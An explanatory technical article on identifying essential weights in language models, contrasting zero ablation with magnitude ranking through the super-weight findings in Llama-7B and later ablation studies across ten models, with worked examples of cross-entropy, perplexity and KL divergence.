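# Identifying Essential Weights in Language Models: Causal Ablation Compared with Magnitude Ranking

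## Removing a weight and measuring what changes

A language model is a program that reads text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training and then fixed, whatever text the model reads. Even a fairly small model has several billion of them. Most can be removed individually without a noticeable effect, but Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that deleting just one of Llama-7B's seven billion weights stopped the model from producing coherent text. They called such a weight a super weight.

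Engineers who compress models need to find the weights a model cannot do without, because rounding one of them off can ruin the model. These weights are also a good place to start for researchers who study how a model computes its answers. There are two basic ways to find them. Magnitude ranking orders the weights by absolute value and treats the largest as the most important. Zero ablation sets one weight to zero, leaves the others unchanged and measures how much the output changes. Magnitude ranking requires sorting the stored weights once, while zero ablation requires a new run of the model for every weight. The two methods do not reliably identify the same weights. For example, the super weight in Llama-7B is not the model's largest weight.

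### What a single weight does

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a stack of layers that passes along a list of numbers for each token. These numbers are called activations, and unlike weights, they change with the text. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. Each block takes the running list, called the main stream, as input and adds its result back to it. The attention block brings in information from other tokens. The feed-forward block then processes each token separately. It expands the list to several times its length, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a matrix called the down-projection (`down_proj` in model code) to return it to the original length. Because the down-projection is the block's last step, its output is added directly to the main stream, where all later layers can use it.

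Yu and colleagues write this step as Y = XWᵀ, where X holds the inputs to the down-projection, one row per token, and W holds the weights. For token i and output j, that comes to

Yᵢⱼ = Σₖ Xᵢₖ Wⱼₖ

For each token, the weight Wⱼₖ multiplies the k-th input, and the product is added to thousands of others to give the j-th output. Zeroing the weight removes its product from that sum and leaves the matrix's other outputs unchanged. Any other changes in the model occur because later layers receive the altered output. One term among thousands is usually negligible, but if the input and the weight are both far larger than their neighbours, their product can make up nearly the whole sum.

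### Why size does not settle importance

Magnitude ranking comes from pruning, the practice of shrinking a network by deleting weights. Engineers traditionally delete the smallest weights first. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) explains that this assumes the output depends less on a weight the closer it is to zero. The method also takes very little computation. *Thanos* (2025), which introduces a competing pruning algorithm, lists as a key advantage of magnitude pruning that it needs only the weight matrix and no sample text.

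But the sum above multiplies each weight by its input, and magnitude ranking ignores the inputs. A weight of 2.0 with an input of 0.01 contributes 0.02 to the output. A weight of 0.5 with an input of 400 contributes 200, ten thousand times as much, but magnitude ranking places it below the first weight because it is smaller.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, based a pruning method on this objection. They noted that inputs of very unequal size are common in large language models, where earlier work had found a few activations about 100 times larger than typical ones. So they scored each weight by its absolute value times the overall size of its input, which they estimated from 128 short samples of text. Removing half the weights in Llama-7B's main matrices lowered average accuracy on seven tasks from 60.0% to 46.9% when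 they chose the weights by magnitude, and to 54.2% when they used the new score.

That experiment concerns the lowest-ranked weights, because pruning removes the weights that look least important. A search for essential weights starts with the highest-ranked ones, where the case for ranking by magnitude is even weaker. Even if every small weight were dispensable, the large ones would not necessarily be essential.

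Even when a weight multiplied by its input gives a large value, the weight may have little effect on the model's predictions. A contribution of 200 may be cancelled by a contribution of −200 from elsewhere, or later layers may not use that output. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) gives an example from a one-layer model. The paper studies virtual weights rather than the weights stored in the model. Virtual weights are products of several matrices that describe the direct effect of one component on another. The largest virtual weight leading directly from the token "IN" to the model's output raises the probability of "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Other parts of the model counteract this weight, and its estimated effect on the predictions is about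 a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective weights from the same token. Other large virtual weights in the model were useful, so size was not always misleading, but it was not reliable without a further check.

### Zeroing a weight and putting it back

The check is to run the model without the weight. The procedure is short:

1. Choose a text and keep it fixed. Run the unmodified model on it and record the probabilities it gives at every position.
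2. Copy the exact stored value of the weight under test.
3. Write zero in its place and change nothing else.
4. Run the model again on the same text, with the same settings.
5. Compare the two sets of probabilities.
6. Write the saved value back, run the model a third time, and confirm that the outputs match those of step 1 exactly.

Restoring the weight and running the model a third time catches editing mistakes. The script may have edited the wrong cell, edited a second one as well, or put back a slightly rounded number. When an experimenter tests thousands of weights in a row, one failed restoration corrupts every later measurement. The third run can also reveal variation unrelated to the weight. Some GPU routines add numbers in a varying order, so even an unmodified model gives slightly different results between runs. The experimenter then has to switch to routines that repeat exactly,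 because otherwise a very small effect cannot be distinguished from no effect.

Zero ablation is a causal test. It runs the same text through a model and a copy with one weight set to zero, so any difference in output is caused by that change. Magnitude ranking only orders weights by size, without changing any of them.

The result is narrow because it only compares a weight's trained value with zero while every other weight stays the same. Replacing the weight with a different value, such as an average, might give a different result. If two weights can serve the same function, deleting either one alone may change almost nothing, even though deleting both would seriously damage the model's performance.

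In an ablation test, a weight is essential if removing it, and changing nothing else, degrades the model's output by more than a threshold stated in advance. The definition needs a threshold because removing nearly any weight shifts the output slightly. The threshold is set in advance because an experimenter who picks it after seeing the results can make the list of essential weights as long or as short as they like.

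Whether a weight appears essential also depends on the test text. A weight that matters only for Python code will look useless if the test text is a novel. The result also applies only to a frozen model, one that receives no further training after the deletion. The LessWrong post *superweight damage repair in olmo 1b utilizing a single row* describes zeroing a super weight in a small open model, then recovering most of the lost performance by training a correction to the surrounding row of the matrix, without restoring the deleted value.

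### Cross-entropy, perplexity and KL divergence

To compare the two runs, an experimenter has to boil down a very large number of probabilities to a figure or two. The most common starting point is cross-entropy (CE), the average penalty for giving a low probability to the token that actually comes next. For a text of N tokens x₁, …, x_N,

CE = −(1/N) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Cross-entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 0.25 has a cross-entropy of ln 4, about 1.386 nats. As the probability of the correct token approaches zero, the loss at that position goes to infinity.

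Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale:

perplexity = exp(CE)

The model in that example has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000. A broken model can score even higher if it confidently predicts the wrong tokens.

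Delta CE is the cross-entropy of the ablated model minus that of the original on the same text. Because perplexity is an exponential, a given Delta CE always multiplies it by the same factor, whatever the starting point:

perplexity of ablated model / perplexity of original = exp(Delta CE)

A Delta CE of 0.01 nats means perplexity rises by about 1%, and a Delta CE of 0.693 nats means it doubles. A rise in perplexity from 5 to 10 is the same change in cross-entropy as a rise from 500 to 1,000, although the second looks much larger in a table, so the ratio of two perplexities is usually more useful than their difference.

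Cross-entropy uses only the probability of the token that turned out to be correct. KL divergence (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler) compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. If P is the original model's distribution at some position and Q the ablated model's, then

KL(P || Q) = Σᵥ P(v) ln [P(v) / Q(v)]

where v runs over the vocabulary. The experimenter averages this over all positions to get KL(original || ablated). At each position it is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

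KL divergence depends on which model comes first. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and an ablation changes their probabilities from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.5, 0.5). KL is 0.637 nats with the original model first and 1.614 nats with the ablated model first. Putting the original first weights the difference in each token's log-probability by the token's probability under the original model. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, used this order when they zeroed whole dimensions of the activations, rather than individual weights, in GPT-2 and three other models. They preferred KL to perplexity or accuracy because they wanted to measure how much the predictions changed, not how well the model performed on a task.

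Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction for compressed models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They classify perplexity as a capability metric, which measures how good a model is, and KL divergence as a distance metric, which measures how far a compressed model has moved from the original.

### When Delta CE and KL agree, and when they part

Consider a single position, and let R be the distribution that the next token of the text really comes from. Each model's expected loss is its average value of −ln(probability) under R. Subtract the original's loss from the ablated model's and the result is

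expected Delta CE = Σᵥ R(v) ln [P(v) / Q(v)]

This is the KL formula with R in place of P at the front. If the text is distributed just as the original model predicts, then R = P and the two measures have the same expected value. An experimenter could arrange this by letting the original model write the test text, sampling from its own probabilities. For any other text the gap between them is

expected Delta CE − KL(P || Q) = Σᵥ [R(v) − P(v)] ln [P(v) / Q(v)]

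and it can be positive or negative.

*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) describes training as minimising the KL divergence between the model's distribution and an approximation of the true distribution of text. A well-trained model's distribution P should therefore be fairly close to the true distribution R on text that resembles the training data, so Delta CE and KL should be similar there if the sample is large enough. There is less reason to expect them to be similar on unfamiliar text.

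A small invented example shows how they part. There are three possible next tokens, and A is the one that actually appears.

| Next token | Original | Ablated | Contribution to KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × ln 1 = 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 × ln 4 = 0.555 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 × ln 0.25 = −0.139 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.416 |

Both models give the correct token a probability of 0.5, so the loss does not change and Delta CE is zero. KL is 0.416 nats because the ablation swapped the probabilities of B and C. If the same context came up many times and the next token followed the original model's predictions, with A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%, the average Delta CE would also be 0.416. If B came up 10% of the time and C 40%, the average Delta CE would be −0.416, and the ablation would have improved the model. KL would be the same in all three cases.

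Delta CE and KL can also disagree when they are averaged over positions. Suppose that zeroing a weight raises the probability of the correct token from 0.2 to 0.4 at one position and lowers it from 0.4 to 0.2 at another. The loss falls by 0.693 nats at the first and rises by 0.693 at the second, so the average Delta CE is zero. KL is never negative, so its values cannot cancel. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, KL would be 0.092 nats at the first position and 0.105 at the second, an average of 0.098.

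Because of this cancellation, Dutta and colleagues argue that anyone who reports perplexity for a compressed model should also report KL divergence. Cancellation is a problem for single weights too. Transformer Circuits Thread researchers found that a typical virtual weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so they needed a lot of text to tell whether it raised or lowered the loss overall.

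Two models can have the same cross-entropy and still make different predictions. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues, 2026) reports an example that does not involve ablation. A 49-billion-weight model was stored at four-bit precision and then retrained in two ways to repair the damage. Retraining on ordinary next-token prediction brought cross-entropy back to 0.408, the same as the original to three decimal places, but KL from the original was 0.311 nats. Retraining the model to copy the original's probabilities gave a slightly worse cross-entropy of 0.416 but a KL of only 0.004 nats. Retraining can alter weights throughout a network, and deleting one weight will not often produce such a clear disagreement between the two measures.

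*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a rough scale for judging the size of a KL. In its experiment, which added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights, all the models kept their baseline accuracy on a range of tasks while KL stayed below 0.01 nats. Above that, accuracy fell roughly linearly. The scale may not apply to deleting a single weight, because the effect could be concentrated at a few positions. An average KL of 0.005 nats could mean a small change at every position, or 5 nats at one position in every thousand and no change at the rest. Checking the KL at individual positions would distinguish these cases before a weight is called harmless.

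An essential weight is one whose removal makes the output worse, so a high KL alone is not enough to identify one. KL measures how much the predictions changed, and Delta CE is needed to show that they got worse on the text in question. In practice, the largest changes do seem to be harmful. Among the virtual weights in the Transformer Circuits Thread note, those with middling effects on the predictions were a mixture of helpful and harmful, while those with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful, so removing them raised the loss.

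### The cost of testing every weight

Ablating every weight in turn and ranking the results would take too long for most researchers. At one second per weight, a model with 7 billion weights would take about 222 years. Each test can take longer than a second. A forward pass requires roughly two arithmetic operations per weight per token, so 100,000 tokens of test text need about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, which take 1.4 seconds on a processor that sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second.

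A thousand such processors, each testing one weight per second, would cut the sweep to 81 days for one model and one text. No realistic amount of hardware would be enough to test every pair of weights, because a model of that size has about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ pairs.

Testing every weight can take too much computation even in a small model. The model in the Transformer Circuits Thread note has only 2.9 million parameters, but these expand into about 331 million virtual weights. Measuring each one's effect on the loss would have taken too much computation, so the researchers measured a random sample of 7,765. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) also samples weights, from four small models. It zeroes one stored weight at a time and compares the runs with and without that weight by KL and Delta CE. The smallest effects it measured,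 below a millionth of a nat, were no larger than the numerical noise.

Random sampling represents typical weights well but is nearly useless for finding rare essential ones. If three weights out of 7 billion are essential, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1 in 230,000 chance of containing any of them.

Most studies work in two stages. A rule that takes little compute first selects candidate weights, and ablation then tests only those. The rule can be magnitude ranking or a first-order estimate, which multiplies each weight by its gradient (the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes) to predict the effect of removing it. Yu and colleagues instead ran the model once on a single prompt and looked for abnormally large values in the input and output of each down-projection. The input spike's position gives k and the output spike's position gives j, which together identify one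 weight, Wⱼₖ. They removed that weight and repeated the search until the largest spikes were mostly gone.

Ablating the candidates shows which ones the rule proposed wrongly, but it cannot find essential weights that the rule never proposed. A study that tests 20 candidates and confirms three may therefore have missed others, and how many it missed depends on how good the rule was.

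## Llama-7B: one weight compared with the 7,000 largest others

Yu and colleagues, from Apple and the University of Notre Dame, posted their study of super weights in November 2024 and revised it in July 2025. Its central experiment compares three versions of Llama-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. The first version is unmodified. In the second, the team set a single weight in the down-projection of layer 2 to zero. In the third, they kept that weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights.

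They measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and on C4, a collection of web pages. They also measured zero-shot accuracy (with no worked examples in the prompts) on seven tasks. The Delta CE column below is calculated from the WikiText-2 perplexities.

| Version of Llama-7B | WikiText-2 perplexity | Delta CE (nats) | C4 perplexity | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
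| Unmodified | 5.67 | 0 | 7.08 | 70.11 |
| Super weight removed | 1,211.11 | 5.36 | 763.65 | 35.14 |
| 7,000 largest other weights removed | 6.08 | 0.07 | 7.57 | 69.22 |

Removing one weight raised the loss on WikiText-2 about 77 times as much as removing the other 7,000 together.

The model is ruined, but in places the team describes the damage as worse than their table shows. Their introduction says that average accuracy "effectively plummets to zero", but it fell to 35.14%. The abstract's claim that accuracy drops to guessing is closer, since they put the average for pure guessing at around 30%. Accuracy fell to nearly zero only on LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage. It dropped there from 73.51% to 0.52%. The other six tasks are multiple choice, so even a broken model gets some answers right by guessing. The abstract also says that perplexity rose by three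 orders of magnitude, but it rose by a factor of 214 on WikiText-2 and 108 on C4, which is closer to two orders of magnitude.

### What the control says about magnitude ranking

Removing the 7,000 weights directly tests magnitude ranking because the method ranks them highest. Some of them are larger than the super weight. Accuracy fell by less than a point on six of the seven tasks and by 3.63 points on LAMBADA. If importance followed size, removing these weights would have lowered accuracy at least as much as removing the super weight alone.

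Deleting the 7,000 weights together also makes the result harder to explain away, because none of them is left to compensate for another. If the team had deleted them one at a time, each deletion might have had little effect only because the remaining large weights compensated for it. Some deletions may have helped the model and offset others that hurt it, but it would take an unlikely coincidence for this to hide an effect of 5 nats.

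Size could still serve as a coarse filter, because the super weight is itself unusually large. SqueezeLLM, a compression method, keeps the most extreme 0.05% of weights at higher precision, and the team found that these always included the super weights. Ablating 7,000 candidates at one second each would take only about two hours. But the ranking does not show which candidate, if any, will break the model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that removing the largest weights did no harm in two other models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B-it.

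### Finding the weight from two spikes

Yu and colleagues found their candidate weight by looking at activations. In Llama models, the feed-forward block multiplies each token's list of numbers by two matrices, the gate projection and the up projection. It passes the gate result through the smooth function SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. It then multiplies the SiLU output by the up-projection result, entry by entry. These products are the inputs Xᵢₖ to the down-projection.

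When one input and the weight it meets are both outliers, their product swamps the rest of the sum, which has 11,008 terms in Llama-7B:

Yᵢⱼ ≈ Xᵢₖ Wⱼₖ

The positions of the two spikes then identify the weight. In Llama-7B, both spikes appear in layer 2, counting from zero. The input spike is at position 7003 and the output spike is at position 3968, so the weight is at row 3968, column 7003 of that layer's down-projection.

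This picks one weight out of about 45 million in the matrix. The caption of the team's plot swaps "row" and "column", but the address they publish for the weight, `layers[2].mlp.down_proj.weight[3968, 7003]`, gives the two indices in the right order.

After zeroing a candidate, the team repeated the search, which matters when several weights feed the same output. Llama-13B has two super weights in layer 2 that both write to output 2231, from inputs 2278 and 6939. The first pass finds the one with the larger input, and a second pass finds the other after the first is zeroed. Most of the models searched had no more than three super weights, and Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct had the most, with six. The instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B had super weights at the same coordinates as the originals.

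The team set no numerical threshold for ending the search. They continued until the largest activations were "greatly suppressed", so another experimenter might stop earlier or later and identify a different set of weights. The search also examines only down-projections, so the finding that super weights always occur there is partly a result of where the team looked.

A spike identifies only a candidate weight. If an output is large because many moderate products add up, the approximation fails and the coordinates point to a weight that does little by itself. Some models may also have no super weight. Ceramic AI's *language models are getting harder to kill* raises this possibility for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward blocks.

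### The super activation

Before researchers knew about the weight, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) described the huge values, a handful of activations that stay nearly constant whatever text the model reads. Some are 100,000 times larger than other activations. Sun et al. argued that the model uses them as fixed bias terms, but did not explain how it produces them.

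Yu and colleagues noticed that the massive activation in Llama-7B first appears right after the super weight, at the output position the weight writes to. They named it the super activation. To check that this was not a coincidence, they zeroed the weight, and the activation shrank by 75%, so the weight supplies most of its value.

Once the activation exists, skip connections carry it past each later block, so no later layer has to reproduce it. A large number written at layer 2 stays until a later block writes a comparable number of the opposite sign. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found blocks that cancel the activation this way near the end of every model they examined. In Llama-2-7B, the feed-forward block of the second layer adds the massive activations, and the feed-forward block of the second-to-last layer removes them. The middle layers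 change the affected positions by amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the activations.

In the model's output, removing the super weight makes stopwords more likely. These are very common words and punctuation marks that carry little meaning. Averaged over 500 LAMBADA prompts, the probability of "the" roughly doubled, that of the full stop rose about fivefold and that of the comma about tenfold. Yu and colleagues also give a single example, in which the intact model follows "Summer is hot. Winter is" with "cold" at a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. The probability of "cold" is then at most 9.0%, so the loss on "cold" rises from 0.21 nats to at least 2.41.

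The team concludes that super weights suppress stopwords. That describes what happens, but the cause may be less specific, since any damage that left a model unable to use the context would also make it predict the most common tokens. The top prediction has a probability of only 9.0%, which suggests that the model's predictions have become very uncertain. This does not fit the team's statement that almost all the probability moves to stopwords.

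### Putting the activation back

To find out whether the super weight matters only because it creates the super activation, Yu and colleagues removed the weight, restored the original super activation at the layer where it first appears, and repeated the tests.

| Task | Unmodified (%) | Weight removed (%) | Weight removed, activation restored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 41.81 | 19.80 | 26.60 |
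| ARC-Easy | 75.29 | 39.60 | 54.63 |
| HellaSwag | 56.93 | 30.68 | 56.93 |
| LAMBADA | 73.51 | 0.52 | 12.79 |
| PIQA | 78.67 | 59.90 | 67.95 |
| SciQ | 94.60 | 39.40 | 61.70 |
| Winogrande | 70.01 | 56.12 | 70.01 |
| Average | 70.11 | 35.14 | 50.09 |

Removal cost 34.97 points of average accuracy, and restoration recovered 14.95 of them, or 43%. (The team's text gives 49.94 and 42%, but the seven scores average 50.09.)

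Even 43% may be too high. The restored scores for HellaSwag and Winogrande match the unmodified model's to a hundredth of a point. Such an exact recovery would be strange while LAMBADA was still 60 points down, so a copying error in the table seems at least as likely. Without those two tasks, the recovery is 31%.

The recovery is even smaller when measured by perplexity. Restoring the super activation lowered perplexity on WikiText-2 from 1,211.11 to 720.57. In cross-entropy terms, the deletion had added 5.36 nats, and the restoration removed 0.52 of them, about 10%. The recovery on C4 is also about 10%. By all of these measures, restoring the super activation repairs some of the damage but leaves most of it.

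Zeroing Wⱼₖ in the down-projection changes only output j, but it does so at every token. Restoring the original value of output j at every token would therefore undo the deletion completely. The team restored it at only some tokens, so the effect that remained must come from the changed values of output j at the others.

The largest activations usually occur at the first token of a text, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that full stops and line breaks can produce them too. If the team restored only the value at the first token, a long Wikipedia passage could still have lacked several others at later full stops and line breaks. Restoring the output at one token after another would show which tokens matter.

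### Scaling the weight from zero to three times its value

Yu and colleagues also multiplied the super weight by factors from 0 to 3 and measured average accuracy on the same tasks.

Making the weight larger improved accuracy only slightly. At the best factor for each model, accuracy rose from 70.12% to 70.51% in Llama-7B, from 72.39% to 72.49% in Llama-13B, from 75.27% to 75.33% in Llama-30B and from 74.05% to 74.09% in Mistral-7B. The researchers chose each factor because it gave the highest average on these same tasks, so some improvement was almost guaranteed, and gains this small could be noise. The largest gain, from 66.19% to 67.54%, came in a copy of Llama-7B that they had compressed to four bits per weight in large blocks. In a summary of the study, Graphcore's researchers put the useful range at roughly one to two times the trained value, with worse performance outside it.

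The flatness of the curve is more informative than the gains. In the main plot for Llama-7B, average accuracy stays between roughly 69% and 70.5% as the scaling factor varies from about 0.5 to 3. At a factor of zero, it is 35.14%. Accuracy evidently depends on the weight being large but not on its exact value, and the drop occurs somewhere between half the trained value and zero.

### How the large activation forms

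In an August 2025 post about the study, Apple listed the origin and precise mechanism of super weights as open questions. Researchers partly answered these questions in 2026 by explaining why the input to the super weight is so large.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked out the algebra for Llama-2-7B. Let h be a token's list of numbers as it enters the feed-forward block, and let gₖ and uₖ be the k-th rows of the gate and up projections. The k-th input to the down-projection is then

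Xₖ = SiLU(gₖ · h) × (uₖ · h)

For tokens that develop massive activations, they found that SiLU changes its input very little. They also found that the two rows point in almost the same direction, so uₖ is roughly a multiple c of gₖ. This gives

Xₖ ≈ c (gₖ · h)²

The input to the super weight therefore grows with the square of how closely h lines up with one direction. The super weight then multiplies that input.

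First tokens line up with this direction because they have no earlier tokens to attend to. For them, attention reduces to the same fixed matrix multiplication in every prompt, which shifts their lists of numbers in the same way. Of the 32,000 tokens in Llama-2-7B's vocabulary, 31,887 produce a massive activation when placed first. This is also why a search for super weights needs only one prompt, and almost any prompt works.

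Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute that this account holds generally. They tested the assumption about SiLU in six models and found it approximately true only in Llama-2-7B. They measured the cosine similarity between SiLU's input and output, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. It was 0.97 in Llama-2-7B and 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

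Their own explanation starts from a single number entering the feed-forward block, at position 894 in Llama-3.2-1B. In one example, it was 8.8 for the first token, while every other number in that token's list was below 2 in absolute value. To test whether a large number at this position was enough to produce massive activations, they fed the block random lists of numbers. The output showed massive activations when they moved the largest number to position 894, but not when they moved it to position 0 or 1742. They also proved that as the number x at a given position grows, the block's output approaches x² times a fixed mixture of down-projection columns. For position 894, a single column makes up nearly all of the mixture.

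In Llama-2-7B the mixture has two main columns, 10411 and 7890. Yu and colleagues list only one super weight for that model, at row 2533 of column 7890. But Mao and colleagues report that the main columns in such a mixture have very similar shapes and concentrate on the same few outputs. Column 10411 therefore probably contributes to the same massive activation, and its entry at row 2533 is an obvious weight to ablate next. A second contributor of this kind could also explain why a quarter of the super activation in Llama-7B, a different model, remained after its super weight was removed.

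The formula implies that weights outside the down-projection may also be essential. Each column's share of the mixture is proportional to the product of one gate weight and one up weight, the two that connect the key position to that column. Setting either to zero would remove the column from the mixture. In Llama-3.2-1B, where one column dominates, a single gate weight and a single up weight are therefore strong candidates for essential weights, and a search confined to down-projections would miss them. Mao and colleagues changed activations rather than weights, so their experiments do not show whether deleting either weight would break the model. The formula also describes the limit of very large x, and 8.8 may be too small for it to hold closely.

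The normalization step just before the feed-forward block also contributes. It divides a token's numbers by their root mean square, then multiplies each by a learned factor. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the massive activation in Qwen3-4B to one layer, where these factors enlarge the first token's numbers much more than those of other tokens before the feed-forward block amplifies them further. They found that the feed-forward block accounts for most of the amplification and that normalization controls the scale. A super weight therefore acts last, after several other sets of weights have contributed to the activation.

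### Attention sinks, and models without large spikes

Normalization may also resolve a puzzle about attention. Language models direct a lot of attention to the first token of a text, whatever it is, and researchers call this token an attention sink. Since super activations usually sit on the first token, Yu and colleagues expected that removing the super weight would also eliminate the sinks, but the sinks remained. However, *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing the first layer's entire feed-forward contribution to the first token eliminated the sinks in Llama-3-8B.

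The two interventions differ in how much of the activation they leave behind. Suppose a token's list has 4,096 numbers, one of them 1,000 and the rest about 0.5. Dividing by the root mean square turns the large number into 64.0 and the others into 0.03. If the large number falls by 75%, to 250, it is still 63.5 after normalization. The spike that reaches the attention block would barely change, so the sink could survive, but the other numbers would grow about fourfold, from 0.03 to 0.13.

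That fits Qiu's proposal, in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, that models use extreme values together with normalization to rescale everything else. If so, deleting a super weight does harm partly because ordinary activations become too large. Nobody has yet shown that this happens in Llama-7B, and the numbers above are only an illustration.

Llama-7B came to depend on its super weight during training, but a model trained differently can work without such extreme activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion weights from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. Their standard model had a largest activation of 3,818 and a perplexity of 10.1. Adding a second normalization step at the output of each block cut the largest activation to 520 and slightly improved perplexity, to 9.8. Replacing normalization with a function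 that limits each number separately cut the largest activation to 153, with a perplexity of 10.0. The researchers did not search these models for super weights, but the two modified models may have none, because their largest activations are so much smaller.

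## Ten models: published coordinates and largest weights

The Llama-7B experiment covers one model from 2023. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (July 2026), Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag of Amazon Web Services tried similar deletions on ten others. In five models, they zeroed super weights at coordinates they credit to Yu and colleagues, who had located theirs from activation spikes. In the other five, they zeroed the two largest down-projection weights by magnitude. They measured perplexity on WikiText-2 and accuracy on two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Easy and Winogrande, where guessing scores about 25% and 50% respectively.

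| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity, before → after | ARC-Easy (%) | Winogrande (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 published | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6 → 27.0 | 61.6 → 49.3 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 published | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3 → 60.5 | 67.5 → 62.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 published | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9 → 34.3 | 73.5 → 51.9 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 1 published | 8.08 → ∞ | 80.3 → 25.6 | 75.3 → 49.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 published | 7.44 → ∞ | 80.8 → 25.1 | 73.9 → 48.2 |
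| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 largest | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3 → 82.2 | 73.3 → 73.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 largest | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5 → 74.9 | 69.4 → 69.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 largest | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3 → 66.3 | 60.9 → 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 largest | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8 → 76.8 | 62.7 → 63.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 largest | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9 → 85.8 | 75.9 → 76.0 |

Perplexities are not directly comparable between model families that split text into tokens differently. *Prox* (2026), a study of models run with many activations set to zero, makes this point about Gemma-3-12B, which has an unusually large vocabulary. Within a row, the ratio of perplexities gives the Delta CE, which is 8.21 nats for OLMo-1B, 8.39 for OLMo-7B and 5.92 for Phi-3-mini, all larger than the 5.36 nats for Llama-7B.

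Among the other five models, Gemma's perplexity changes the most, falling by 0.17%. The team mistakenly reports every change as below 0.1%. The remaining four models' perplexities are unchanged to two decimal places, so any effect is smaller than about 0.001 nats. That is far too small to make a weight essential, although a typical weight may have an even smaller effect.

Accuracy in these five models changed by less than half a percentage point. The largest change was in Llama-3.2-3B, which answered ten more of the 2,376 ARC-Easy questions correctly after the deletion. The team suggests that the deleted weights may have been slightly harmful. Chance seems a more likely explanation, since perplexity did not improve and the deletion could have flipped a few near-tied answers.

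Mistral-7B lost one published weight, but the other four models each lost two or more at once, so their collapse does not show that each weight was essential by itself. In a separate experiment, *superweight damage repair in olmo 1b utilizing a single row* zeroed just one of OLMo-1B's two published weights, and perplexity on a slice of WikiText-2 rose from 17.4 to 2,884.3, an increase of 5.11 nats in log-perplexity.

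### What an infinite perplexity means

Perplexity is infinite only if the average loss is infinite, which happens when the model gives a correct token a probability of exactly zero. One such token in the text is enough, because its loss is infinite and so is any average that includes it.

A computed perplexity can also be infinite when the true value is finite. The largest number in the common 16-bit format is 65,504, so a perplexity calculated in that format overflows once the average loss passes 11.09 nats. In 32-bit format, the limit is 88.7 nats. Overflow can also start inside the model. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes activations in Gemma-3 that exceed the 16-bit range and become infinite.

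Subramanian and colleagues ran most of their models in 16-bit format and report only that perplexity "diverged", so the cause is unknown. If they also calculated the exponential in 16 bits, a perplexity only 1.4 times OLMo-1B's would have overflowed to infinity. Broken models can give enormous finite values when the number format can represent them. After Owen and colleagues zeroed the massive activations in two models, WikiText perplexity was 2.6 × 10⁷ for Mistral-7B-v0.3 and 2.8 × 10²⁴ for Gemma-7B.

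The infinite perplexities therefore do not show that Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B suffered more damage than OLMo-1B. Accuracy near chance on both ARC-Easy and Winogrande is better evidence of collapse. In a related experiment in *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) zeroed the rows of Llama-3-8B's gate and up projections that produce the five largest inputs to an early down-projection. Perplexity on WikiText rose from 5.75 to only 104.57, yet accuracy fell to 29.1% on ARC-Easy and 50.3% on Winogrande, nearly as low as in the Amazon experiment.

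Switching to KL divergence would not avoid the problem, because KL(original || ablated) is also infinite if the ablated model gives zero probability to any token that has nonzero probability under the original. It would be more informative to calculate the losses in 32 bits and report the average loss itself, with a count of the positions where the loss is infinite.

### Large weights that do nothing

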